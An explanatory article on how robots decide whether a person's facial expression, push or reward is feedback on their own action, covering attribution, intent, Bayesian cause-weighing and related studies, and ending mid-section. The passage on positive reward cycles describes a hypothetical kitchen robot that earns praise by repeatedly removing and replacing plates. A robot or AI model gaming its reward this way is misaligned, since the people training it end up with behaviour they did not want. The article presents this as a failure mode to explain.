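# Deciding whether a human's expression is meant as feedback for a robot: intent, context and attention

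## Learning from people's reactions, and the question of what they react to

A person who laughs, frowns or pushes an object aside while a robot works nearby may be showing how well the robot is doing, and researchers in human-robot interaction build systems that try to use such responses to improve the robot's behaviour. In this field, a *reaction* is any observable response of a person, whatever caused it. People react to many things besides the robot, so the robot needs to estimate what a frown was about before it can learn from it. That estimate is the *attribution* of the reaction.

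Kate Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale University, uses a video clip in her talks to show how hard it is to tell what a person is reacting to. In the clip, which she described in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), a woman playing a version of the arcade game Space Invaders with a robot looks confused and upset. The state of the game suggests she was reacting to losing a life for the first time, after an alien hit her spaceship and it disappeared. Someone who saw only her face and knew she was playing with a robot would probably take the look as criticism of whatever the robot had just done. Candon concluded that a system trying to work out what the player thought of the robot should filter this look out.

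The clip comes from an online study that Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*. The study tested whether players' faces help to predict which style of help they prefer. The "robot" was a second spaceship on the screen, controlled by simple rules. Each player started with four lives and lost one whenever an enemy or its bullet hit them. The co-player sometimes crossed to the human's side of the screen to shoot enemies there, so the player could react to at least two things, how her own game was going and what the co-player did. Candon does not say what the co-player was doing when the woman's face changed. Human viewers judged from the game that she was reacting to losing a life. If they were right, which is plausible, software could correctly label her expression "upset" and still draw the wrong lesson, for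 example that she disliked what the co-player did.

### What the robot is trying to learn

A learning robot has a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It improves the policy using a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how good they are. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated taxi that gets +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock, −5 for hitting a parked car and 0 for everything else. A policy that heads for passengers and steers round parked cars does well under this reward function, but it would do badly if the values for passengers and parked cars were swapped.

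A programmer can write down the reward values for a taxi game, but often can't do so for a kitchen robot because they differ from one cook to the next. Some people want the cheese on top of the pizza, and others want it under the vegetables. Some would like the robot to take over the cooking, and others would like it to do only the dishes. The robot therefore has to estimate the reward function from the person in front of it.

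*Explicit feedback* is a signal that someone gives on purpose to tell the robot how it is doing, such as a button press for "good job" or "bad job". Its meaning is clear, but people tend to give little of it. AIhub reports that when Candon's group sat a small humanoid robot beside people playing Space Invaders and invited them to rate its play, the players gave few ratings because they were busy with the game. *Implicit feedback* is a reaction that carries information about the robot's performance, although the person did not intend it as a message to the robot. Cui and colleagues mention scowls at robot vacuum cleaners and raised eyebrows at cruise control. Candon gives an example that involves no facial expression, in which a person sets aside an object that a robot has just handed over, which implies that it was the wrong thing to hand over at that moment.

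In her dissertation, Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, puts the practical difference this way: the meaning of explicit feedback is apparent, while the meaning of implicit feedback "must be inferred". One can go a step further. On the definition above, the upset look after the lost life was not implicit feedback on the co-player at all, since it probably carried no information about the co-player's performance. It was only a reaction. A system cannot first collect the implicit feedback and then ask what it refers to, because deciding that something is implicit feedback already involves an attribution. (Whether the person also wanted the robot to notice is a separate matter.)

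### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues state the task mathematically and call it "learning from implicit human feedback". They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions, and change what the agent can see. The resulting model has eight parts, ⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩. The right-hand column below shows what each part is in the shared game.

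| Part | Meaning | In the shared game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states, or situations | positions of ships and enemies, lives left, the player's own condition |
| A | the actions open to the robot | move left, move right, shoot |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | how likely a shot is to remove an enemy |
| d₀ | the probabilities of the starting states | the opening screen |
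| γ | a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that makes later rewards count for less | the weight of a success late in the game against one now |
| Rᴴ | the person's reward function, hidden from the robot | how much this player values help on her side of the screen |
| Xᴴ | the observations that contain implicit feedback | webcam images of her face |
| Ξ | the observation function: the probability of each observation, given the states and actions so far and Rᴴ | how likely an upset look is after this run of play, for a player with these wishes |

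The robot tries to find a policy that maximizes the expected return, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t under the person's own reward function, Rᴴ. Unlike the agent in an ordinary Markov decision process, the robot never receives these rewards. It has to infer Rᴴ from observations of the person, which are not synchronized with its own actions.

Bayes' rule shows how the backward step can work. Write τ for the states and actions so far and x for the reaction. Then

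P(Rᴴ | x, τ) ∝ Ξ(x | τ, Rᴴ) · P(Rᴴ),

where P(Rᴴ) is the robot's estimate of the person's wishes before the reaction. A reaction shifts the estimate only if it is more likely under some reward functions than under others. Take the upset look again. A player who has just lost her first life will probably look upset whether she enjoys the co-player's help or resents it. Ξ has about the same value in both cases, and the estimate stays where it was. Now delete the lost life from τ. What remains is an upset look that follows some move by the co-player, and such a look is more likely from a player who resents the help. The estimate shifts, although the face and the rule of inference are the same as before.

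Attribution therefore depends heavily on what S contains. Cui and colleagues define S to include not only the states of the task but also every environmental and human factor that affects the chance of a given observation. In principle, this includes a spilled drink or a bad night's sleep. No robot senses all of that, so the definition accommodates the attribution problem without solving it.

Their fuller model treats the person's reward function as fixed over time but lets the reactions vary, because reactions also depend on how the person currently understands the task and the robot's policy. A manoeuvre that startles someone on Monday may get no reaction on Friday, even though the person's opinion of it hasn't changed.

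### Why the laboratory hides the question

To train a system that reads reactions, researchers need examples of reactions whose cause they know. They usually get them by arranging a room so that a reaction has only one likely cause.

Cui and colleagues had 17 people watch the simulated taxi, one at a time in an isolated room. Participants started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each session. They gained or lost a dollar for each point the taxi gained or lost under the reward function, and the experimenters added or removed chips after every session. Participants practised driving first, so that fewer of their reactions would come from getting used to the game. The researchers also let them choose how their taxi looked, hoping this would make them care more. To discourage deliberate teaching, the researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research.

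Because this setup ties people's facial expressions to the taxi, the researchers could label each stretch of video with the reward the taxi had just received and train a neural network to predict the label. The trained network ranked the taxi's events better than chance. Its inputs were facial movements and head motion. Cui and colleagues left out the state of the task and the robot's action because they wanted a mapping that they could carry over to other tasks. That omission does little harm in the isolated room, but in the Space Invaders game it would remove the information needed to explain the player's expression.

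This arrangement is still in use. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a neck-worn camera to record paid participants as each sat alone and watched 30 short videos. Ten showed a robot failing, ten showed a person failing, and ten were controls in which nothing went wrong. The labels came from the videos, so whatever a face did after the moment of failure counted as a reaction to failure, and whatever it did during a control video counted as neutral. Because failures by robots and people received the same label, a detector trained this way can at best report that someone is reacting to a failure, not whether the robot caused it. The experiment was meant to compare ways of sensing the face, but a robot in a busy kitchen would need to distinguish reactions to its own failures from reactions to other people's.

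*Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work and notes that many studies rely on data from controlled laboratories. It also notes that facial expressions have many causes besides a robot's failure. People adjust to light, sneeze and yawn, and someone working with a robot may be reacting to their own action. The paper recommends treating social cues as signals that correlate with failure, without trying to work out what each one means or what caused it. This is reasonable but limited, because the correlation depends on the setting as well as the face. Frowns accompany robot errors very reliably when there is nothing else to frown at, but the same frown is weaker evidence when there is also a hot stove and a ringing phone, and the laboratory data cannot show how much weaker.

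Cui and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their observers focused on the agent, but people in other settings are often busy with their own tasks, so a system there would also have to infer whether a reaction is relevant to the robot. Candon and Vázquez (2022), in *Context2*, also note that participants only watched the agent and did not interact with it. The high stakes and the empty room produce clean training data, so we can infer little from success there about how often a robot would misattribute reactions in a home.

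### False attribution and missed feedback

A robot can get attribution wrong in two ways. The first is *false attribution*, treating a reaction to something else as feedback on the robot's action. Suppose a kitchen robot hands the cook a spoon just as the cook touches a hot pan and winces. If the robot takes the wince as a reaction to the spoon, it will infer that the cook dislikes being handed spoons and will offer fewer of them. The mistake may last, because the robot will then have fewer chances to see the cook pleased to get one.

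Sometimes a person is reacting to the robot, but the system links the reaction to the wrong part of the robot's behaviour. Candon and Vázquez imagine a person smiling just after the robot has handed them a spoon, which may well mean that the help was welcome. The same smile while the robot is only standing and watching may mean that the person feels awkward being watched. If the robot attributed this second smile to a spoon it had handed over some minutes earlier, it could mistake awkwardness for approval and learn something false.

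Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied a close relative of this error, with physical pushes in place of facial expressions. In their leading example a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot's reward function has no term for distance from people, though it has one for distance from the table. Her push happens to change the arm's height as well, and the robot learns to carry things closer to the table. The usual learning rule makes this almost unavoidable:

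new weights = old weights − α · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path)).

Φ adds up the features that the robot knows about along a path, the weights set how much each feature counts, and α sets the size of the step. The rule treats every push as being about these features. When Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a real robot arm, pushes aimed at a feature outside the robot's model still changed the weights of the features inside it by amounts too large to neglect. To correct for this, they scale each update by the estimated probability that the push was relevant to anything the robot knows about, which can reduce the update to zero.

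*Missed feedback* is the opposite error, in which the robot discards or overlooks a reaction to its action. If a robot folds the blankets onto the chair and dismisses its owner's grimace each evening as noise, it will keep putting them there. Candon told AIhub that someone who is still correcting a robot about the blankets after three days will stop using the robot.

Feedback is also easier to miss when people's facial reactions weaken. In data that Candon analysed from 72 people who each played six games with a humanoid robot, facial movement during the robot's visits to the player's side of the screen was weaker in the last two games than in the middle two. The robot had changed its strategy in between, which could explain some of the drop. But the first visit of the third game also drew more movement than the last visit of the fourth, and the robot used the same strategy in both games.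 A system tuned to the strong reactions of the first half hour might miss later, fainter ones and fail to adjust.

Guarding against one error tends to increase the other. A designer could keep the system from misreading the woman in the clip by having it ignore every expression in the few seconds after a player loses a life. But that filter would also discard the expression of a player who lost a life because her partner had flown past the alien and left it alone.

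## Intent: about the robot, addressed to the robot, or neither

Even when a robot has correctly traced a frown to its own action, the person may not have been trying to tell it anything. A reaction is *about the robot* if something the robot did, or failed to do, caused it. A reaction is *addressed to the robot* if the person intends the robot to perceive it and learn from it, answer it or obey it. A reaction can have either property without the other because the first depends on its cause and the second on the person's intention.

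| | Addressed to the robot | Not addressed to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **About the robot** | A cook scolds the robot for dropping a plate | The cook complains to a friend about the dropped plate |
| **Not about the robot** | The cook gives the robot a new order, to fetch a lemon | The cook frowns at a message on her phone |

Explicit feedback belongs in the top left cell, but so do some expressions that aren't feedback. If the robot halts in a doorway and the cook asks "Are you stuck?", the halt caused her question and she wants an answer, but she hasn't judged the robot's behavior. Implicit feedback mostly belongs in the top right cell.

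Whether a remark is about the robot and whether it is addressed to the robot matter for different reasons. If a cook says of the robot to a friend, "I could throw that thing out of the window", the remark is good evidence that the cook is dissatisfied. The robot should learn from it but not treat it as an order.

The same words can fall into different categories depending on what happened before. "A lemon, please" is a new order if the cook has just decided she wants one. If she asked for a lemon a minute ago and the robot brought a lime, it is a correction, so it is about the robot as well as addressed to it.

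### Sarcasm, smiles at mistakes and talking to doors

Suppose the robot spills flour and the cook says "good job" sarcastically. The remark is about the robot, but it may not be addressed to the robot. She may expect the robot to understand the sarcasm, or she may be speaking only to amuse her sister across the table. In both cases she disapproves, so a system that counts "good job" as a reward will learn the opposite of what she thinks, even if it correctly identifies what prompted the remark and whom she was addressing.

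A smile at a robot's mistake is about the robot but usually addressed to nobody, and it need not express approval. Arizona Public Radio's *What's In A Smile?* (2012) describes an experiment by Ehsan Hoque, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, in which 10 percent of participants smiled when asked to act frustrated, but 90 percent smiled when he actually frustrated them. *Smiling in Pain* reports that participants smiled in 19 percent of the trials with painful heat, and more often beside their partner than beside an experimenter.

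People also scold things that cannot hear them. Cui and colleagues say they have scolded automatic doors. Such a rebuke is about the door and is phrased as if spoken to it, but it is not addressed to the door in the sense used here, because the speaker doesn't expect the door to respond to the words. Robots are less clear-cut, because many owners of a robot vacuum cleaner probably have no settled view of what it can hear, and someone who snaps at it may only half intend it to respond.

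### Grice on signs and meaning

A sigh that someone wants others to overhear is harder to classify, but it helps to distinguish two senses of "to mean", as Grice (1957) did in *Meaning*. In "Those spots mean measles", the spots are a natural sign, so nobody can consistently add that the patient doesn't have measles. In "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full", one can add that the conductor made a mistake and the bus has room. The rings still meant that the bus was full because somebody meant that by them, which Grice called nonnatural meaning.

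On Grice's account, a person means something by an act only if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience *through* the audience's recognition of that intention. He reached this definition by rejecting two simpler ones. The first required only an intention to make someone believe something. But a man might leave B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective suspects B, and nobody would say that he meant by the handkerchief that B was the murderer. The second added that the audience should recognize the intention. Grice's counterexample is a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help. The mother may recognize the child's intention, but the pallor would worry her even if she didn't.

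In one of his examples, a policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving. Similarly, someone can stop a robot vacuum cleaner by putting a foot in front of it, whether or not the robot can recognize what she wants, but a wave will stop it only if the robot takes the wave as a request to stop.

Grice also considered frowning. An onlooker may treat a spontaneous frown as a natural sign of displeasure. A deliberate frown usually leads to the same conclusion, but only if the onlooker thinks it is meant to convey displeasure. If the onlooker knows the frown is deliberate and sees no such purpose behind it, perhaps because the person is practising faces for a play, the onlooker has much less reason to think the person is displeased.

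A robot can therefore treat a leaked grimace as evidence and learn from it, even if the person didn't mean to communicate anything. But Grice's natural signs are infallible by definition, since spots on someone without measles never meant measles. The robot can't be that certain about what a grimace indicates.

Grice argued that a person who means something must assume there is some chance that the audience will recognize the intention. What people try to tell a robot therefore depends on what they think it can understand. Someone who believes that a robot can understand only "yes" and "no" may say "no" for "not there", "not yet" and "not so fast". To interpret that "no", the robot would need some estimate of what the speaker thinks it can understand.

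If the cook fakes a weary sigh and hopes the robot will take it as spontaneous, the case is like the planted handkerchief. If she is really weary and openly lets the robot hear her sigh, the case is like the pale child. By Grice's test she means nothing by either sigh, because she relies on each to work as a symptom of weariness. Under the definition used here she addresses both to the robot, since she wants it to hear and respond, so address is broader than Grice's meaning. The faked sigh shows that she wants the robot to do something, but it is weak evidence of how tired she is.

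### Bowlers, judo fighters and their audiences

Even spontaneous smiles can depend on an audience as well as on feelings. In *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, Kraut and Johnston (1979) observed bowlers over 1,793 balls. The bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to others, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study, of 166 balls, they rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled when they faced their friends. The researchers also observed 3,726 faces at a hockey game and 663 pedestrians in good and bad weather.

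*Are smiles a sign of happiness?* (Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols, 2014) gives the smiling rates from this work and from a later study in which Ruiz-Belda and colleagues (2003) filmed bowlers after strikes and soccer fans after goals.

| Study and people observed | Probability of a smile while interacting | While not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Kraut and Johnston: bowlers | .42 | .04 |
| Kraut and Johnston: hockey fans | .27 | .12 |
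| Kraut and Johnston: pedestrians | .62 | .12 |
| Ruiz-Belda and colleagues: bowlers | .78 | .09 |
| Ruiz-Belda and colleagues: soccer fans | .70 | .07 |

The main criticism came from Matsumoto and Willingham (2006), who studied photographs of judo fighters at the Athens Olympics. Of 40 fighters who had just won a gold- or bronze-medal match, 29 showed a Duchenne smile, which also tightens the muscles around the eyes and which many psychologists regard as a sign of real happiness. Matsumoto and Willingham concluded that the smiles were unrelated to the presence of other people, and that the earlier studies had missed the link between smiling and emotion because their methods were flawed. For instance, a bowling strike in the middle of a game may not make anyone very happy.

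Crivelli and colleagues objected that these were still pictures by a sports photographer, with no record of who was interacting with whom, so they filmed judo fighters themselves. In their first study, only 8 of the 55 fighters who won a match at a Spanish national championship showed a Duchenne smile within seven seconds, and all 8 did so while gesturing to the audience. That is a small number, and the result of the match mattered too, since 7 of the 8 were among the 26 fighters who had won medals. But if happiness alone produces smiles, it is hard to explain why so many happy winners did not smile. *Facial and Vocal Expressions of Emotion* (Russell, Bachorowski and Fernández-Dols, 2003) reviewed the wider research and concluded, rightly it seems, that pleasant feelings and smiling go together but happiness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a smile.

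The audience for an expression does not have to be in the room. In *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, Fridlund (1991) showed 64 students a pleasant videotape of babies, animals and a comedy sketch, and measured the electrical activity of their smiling muscles. A quarter came and watched alone, a quarter watched alone but believed a friend was taking tests down the hall, a quarter watched alone but believed a friend was watching the same tape in another room, and a quarter watched beside a friend. Students smiled more the more social the viewing was, but their reported emotion did not explain the increase. Fridlund suggested that people alone often make faces for an imagined partner, and he counted talking to houseplants and errant golf balls as related behaviour.

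None of these audiences was a robot, so the rates in the table do not carry over to a kitchen. They are still a reason not to assume that a person with a blank face feels nothing. A cook bent over the stove may be delighted with the robot and show nothing, as most of the judo winners did. The results also complicate the top right cell of the scheme. A cook who laughs with her sister when the robot drops a spoon is reacting to the robot, but how much she laughs may depend mostly on her sister.

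### Deliberate signals that do not grade the last action

Feedback buttons seem to avoid the problem of judging intent, since people press them on purpose and for the robot. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested what people use them for. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment and click on an object to show what the message was about. Participants were told that the messages were feedback and that they could not tell Sophie what to do.

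Many tried to anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it sat empty on the shelf. No correct step of the recipe ends with an empty bowl on the shelf, so the researchers interpreted these rewards as guidance, meaning roughly "use this next". For 8 people, fewer than half of the rewards they attached to an object were for the object Sophie had last used. In terms of the four cells, such guidance is addressed to the robot but is not about anything it has done, because the person is using the feedback button to give an instruction. Sophie's learning algorithm had no way to represent guidance, and credited the reward to whatever she had just done.

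The rewards were also mostly positive (69.8% on average), and most participants gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, and several participants said they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly respond to them.

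People changed their signals as they learned how the robot worked. They gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they noticed the rewards were helping. Many stopped clicking on objects once they found it made no difference. The same button press could therefore come from a different intention at the start of a session than at the end.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), go further and question whether people intend their rewards as rewards at all. They compare two kinds of learner. A reward-maximizing learner treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action *a* in a situation *s* by the feedback *f* it gets now plus the discounted feedback it can expect afterwards:

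Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …],

where the maximum is over the policies it could follow from then on. An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the behaviour that the teacher wants, the target policy π*. After a history *h* of actions and feedback, it estimates

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) · Πᵢ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*).

A learner that maximizes reward and one that treats rewards as signs of what the teacher wants can learn very different things from the same teacher. Suppose a dog's owner wants it to walk four steps along a path and into the house. She gives it a biscuit, worth 1, for each step towards the house and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor γ = 0.9, walking straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.4. Stepping forward and back forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or about 5.3. A dog that only wants biscuits will pace up and down outside,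 while a dog that takes them as signs of what its owner wants will go in. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. Someone who intends their feedback as reinforcement should avoid creating one.

In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 virtual dogs each make a single move on a grid of nine tiles, and responded on a scale that ran from a mild shock through scolding and praise to treats. Thirty-six of the people created at least one positive reward cycle. In later experiments, participants taught one dog over time, and then taught learning algorithms that responded to their feedback. This gave them the chance to see a dog exploit a cycle and correct the problem, but the bias towards communication remained. The physical nature of a shock or a treat did not explain the bias either, since 36 of 40 people given a purely physical scale created cycles, as did 35 of 40 given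 a purely verbal one.

The same failure could occur in a kitchen. If someone praises a robot each time it puts a plate in the rack, and the robot maximizes praise, it can earn more by taking plates out and putting them back in. It would do better to treat the praise as evidence about what the person wants, but it would still need a correct model of how people give feedback. Of the 39 participants, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but another 16 responded mainly to whether the dog was on a permitted tile, so they rewarded dogs even for walking the wrong way along the path. A learner that took every reward to mean "right move" would have misinterpreted this second group's feedback.

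### Performing for the robot

People can also use facial expressions deliberately to give feedback. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 people train an agent to play Infinite Mario, a platform video game, using TAMER, a method in which an agent learns from a person's evaluations of its behaviour. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from a trainer's face whether the feedback was positive or negative. Predictions were more accurate when they told trainers to use facial expressions, and when they added competition. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone.

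By contrast, Cui and colleagues did not tell their taxi observers to teach or to react, and the observers' faces were hard to read. Six of the paper's authors watched recordings from all 17 participants beside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank its three kinds of object by reward. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is chance and −1 is exactly backwards, their scores averaged 0.21 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.57. These results are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who predicted the sign of feedback rather than the value of game events, but both fit the idea that faces are easier to read when people make expressions on purpose.

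That gain comes with a change in what the face is evidence of. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a common classification that lists facial expressions as implicit feedback, and finds it too broad. But a trainer who smiles because the researcher asked for expressions is giving explicit feedback. Her smile may then convey everything that Thomaz and colleagues found in button presses, including encouragement and hints about what to do next.

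This can happen without such an instruction. Someone who notices that the robot brings more snacks when she smiles has a reason to smile when she wants a snack. Someone who finds that small frowns have no effect may start to exaggerate them, much as Sophie's teachers dropped the signals that did not work. Believing that someone is watching can also make a face more or less expressive. In *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity*, some participants showed less activity in the smiling muscle when they looked at a person with a neutral face and believed that the person could see them. The researchers suggest that people avoid smiling at someone who has not smiled at them. It is uncertain how far a robot's camera has similar effects, though Sophie's teachers treated even a cartoon robot as someone to encourage.

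A system trained on spontaneous expressions has trouble with acted ones. A detector trained on the real frustration of Hoque's participants, for example, would misread a user who put on a frustrated face for the robot to see. A detector trained on the participants' acted frustration would learn that frustrated people don't smile, and would then misread most people who really were frustrated.

### Does intent matter if the reaction is informative?

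The argument that a robot should ignore intent is largely right. If smiles tend to follow good actions, the robot can learn from them, whatever anyone intended by them. Bayes' rule uses only how probable a reaction is under different wishes, so it also works for grimaces that nobody meant. A robot that waited for deliberate messages would miss the complaint to a friend, the wince and the object that someone quietly puts aside.

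But these probabilities depend on the person's intent. Suppose a robot folds a napkin in a new way and its owner smiles. The robot initially assigns equal probability to her liking and disliking the fold. The figures in this example are invented. If the smile is spontaneous, it might have a probability of 0.6 if she likes the fold and 0.2 if she doesn't, so the robot should raise its estimate that she likes it from 50% to 75%. But if she knows the robot is watching her face and wants to encourage it for trying, she might smile with probability 0.8 if she likes the fold and 0.7 if she doesn't. The same smile should then raise the estimate only to 53%.

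If the robot cannot tell which kind of smile it saw, it should average over the possibilities. Writing *i* for the person's intention and the other symbols as before,

Ξ(x | τ, Rᴴ) = Σᵢ P(x | i, τ, Rᴴ) · P(i | τ, Rᴴ).

If each kind of smiler is equally likely whatever she thinks of the fold, the averaged probabilities are 0.7 and 0.45, and the estimate rises to 61%. Intent is then just one more factor in the probability of the reaction, as a defender of the original claim can reply. But the robot now has to estimate intent, contrary to the claim's practical advice to ignore it.

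Intent also affects the meaning of a blank face. If the owner has been frowning on purpose at every mistake, and she doesn't frown as she watches the robot wipe the table, she is probably satisfied with the table. The same blank face is only weak evidence of satisfaction if she has never thought of her expressions as signals.

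## Weighing the possible causes of a reaction

A robot can average over the possible causes of a reaction, just as it can over a person's possible intentions. In the simplest version, the cause is either the robot's latest action (A) or something else (O). The robot estimates which it was from cues such as the person's face and gaze direction. This two-cause model is meant for explanation and does not describe any particular robot, though some published methods share its structure.

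### From prior odds to posterior odds

Write x for everything the robot observes about the reaction. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each cause:

P(A | x) = P(x | A) · P(A) / P(x)

P(O | x) = P(x | O) · P(O) / P(x)

Dividing one line by the other removes P(x), which is hard to estimate, and leaves the odds:

P(A | x) / P(O | x) = [P(A) / P(O)] · [P(x | A) / P(x | O)]

The left side is the posterior odds that the robot caused the reaction. The right side contains the prior odds, from before the robot looked at the person, and the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better A predicts the observations than O does. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

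Suppose x consists of a facial expression f and a gaze direction g. If the two are independent once the cause is fixed, the likelihood ratio splits into one factor for each cue:

P(A | x) / P(O | x) = [P(A) / P(O)] · [P(f | A) / P(f | O)] · [P(g | A) / P(g | O)]

Treating cues as independent makes it easy to add more of them, but the assumption is often false. Head direction and gaze direction, for instance, are nearly the same cue, so a robot that multiplies in a factor for each will count one glance twice. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains that classifiers that make this assumption usually produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they still tend to rank cases in the right order. A robot built this way may correctly judge which of two grimaces is more likely to be about its action, but be far too confident in its estimate for each.

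The model also assumes that exactly one of A and O is true, but both causes can contribute to a reaction. For example, someone with a headache may grimace at a badly placed cup that she would otherwise have ignored.

### A grimace at a shelved cup

Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf and its owner grimaces. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Before looking at her, the robot gives a probability of 0.3 to A, meaning that whatever her face does at this moment will be a response to the shelving. It gives a probability of 0.2 to D, meaning that she dislikes where the cup is. If she is responding to the robot, she grimaces with probability 0.5 if she dislikes the placement and 0.05 if she doesn't. If she is responding to something else, she grimaces with probability 0.1, whatever she thinks of the cup. She looks at the robot with probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under O. (How a robot measures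 gaze is a separate problem.)

The robot first needs the probability of a grimace under A, which depends on whether she dislikes the placement:

P(grimace | A) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

The likelihood ratio for the grimace is therefore 0.14 / 0.1 = 1.4. If she is looking at the robot, the ratio for her gaze is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, so the posterior odds are

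0.43 × 1.4 × 4 = 2.4,

which corresponds to a probability of 2.4 / 3.4, or about 0.71, that she is reacting to the robot. Most of the change comes from her gaze. The grimace alone would have moved the probability only from 0.30 to 0.375, because people in this example grimace at other things nearly as often.

The robot also wants to know whether she dislikes the placement. For that it has to keep track of four possibilities.

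| Cause and opinion | Prior | × grimace | × gaze on robot | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's action, dislikes placement | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.0240 | 50% |
| Robot's action, doesn't dislike it | 0.24 | 0.012 | 0.0096 | 20% |
| Something else, dislikes placement | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.0028 | 6% |
| Something else, doesn't dislike it | 0.56 | 0.056 | 0.0112 | 24% |

The two rows in which she dislikes the placement add up to a probability of about 0.56. If she grimaces while looking elsewhere, the gaze factors swap, so the probability of A falls to 0.13 and the probability of dislike to 0.27.

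A robot that assumes every reaction is about itself would ignore the lower two rows and put the probability of dislike at 0.10 / 0.14, or 0.71, wherever she was looking. That estimate is somewhat too high if she was looking at the robot and far too high if she was looking elsewhere, because then the grimace should barely have changed the probability from its initial value of 0.2.

Calm faces are evidence too. If she watches the robot and doesn't grimace, the same arithmetic lowers the probability of dislike from 0.20 to 0.15. If she is looking elsewhere and doesn't grimace, it falls only to 0.19. These changes are small, but calm faces are much more common than grimaces. A robot that updates on grimaces and ignores calm faces will eventually become confident that its owner dislikes the placement, whether or not she does, because she will grimace at something now and then and nothing will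 lower the estimate.

### Published methods with the same structure

In robotics, the published method most similar to this model is the one Bobu and colleagues use for pushes on a robot arm. Their hidden variable r is 1 if the push concerns a feature in the robot's model, such as the height of the arm, and 0 if it concerns something outside the model. They start with equal probabilities for the two values, update the probabilities using a cue, and sum over both values when estimating what the person wants.

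The cue is wasted effort. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest one, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it straight down, so the difference is small and β̂ is large. Someone who pushes mostly sideways and lowers the arm only by accident uses much more force than lowering it required, so β̂ is small. This suggests that she wanted something else. Bobu and colleagues told people which feature to correct and recorded their pushes to learn how β̂ is distributed in each case.

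They then tested the method with 12 people, who corrected the arm as it carried a cup. Each person tried both this method and the ordinary rule, which learns fully from every push, without being told how either worked. The new method kept the arm significantly closer to the path the person wanted when the correction concerned something outside the robot's model, and it performed about as well as the ordinary rule when the model included the relevant feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. This is good evidence that a robot can learn less from irrelevant input without learning slowly from relevant input, at least when it has a cue as informative as effort and has seen labelled examples.

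Their method addresses a slightly different problem, however. A push on a robot's arm is always about the robot in the sense used here, and r concerns which aspect of the robot's behaviour the person had in mind. A grimace may have nothing to do with the robot. Wasted effort also has no obvious facial counterpart, so a robot that reads faces would need other cues.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, replace the yes-or-no variable with a sliding scale of confidence. The robot jointly estimates what the person wants and how well any of its hypotheses explain her input. If no hypothesis fits, confidence drops for all of them and the robot learns little. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that input about something outside the model can still happen to fit a hypothesis well.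 The richer the model, the more often this will happen, and only further input can expose the mistake. In the cup example, if the owner happens to grimace at a phone message just as the cup touches the shelf, the grimace fits "she dislikes the placement" perfectly.

Psychologists had earlier used the same structure to explain how people combine sights and sounds. When a ventriloquist's puppet moves its mouth, the audience hears the voice as coming from the puppet because they take the two to have a common cause. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) showed 19 people brief flashes and played them brief tones, each from one of five positions, and asked them where both had come from. A model that weighed a common cause against separate causes accounted for 97% of the variance in the average responses. It fitted much better than a model that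 always merged the two signals, and better than one that never did. Those two simpler models resemble robots that treat every reaction, or none, as a response to themselves. The experiment shows people weighing hidden causes quickly, in a task that needs no deliberation, though it did not test how they read faces.

### Discarding, weighting and averaging

Once the robot has a probability for A, it can use it in at least three ways.

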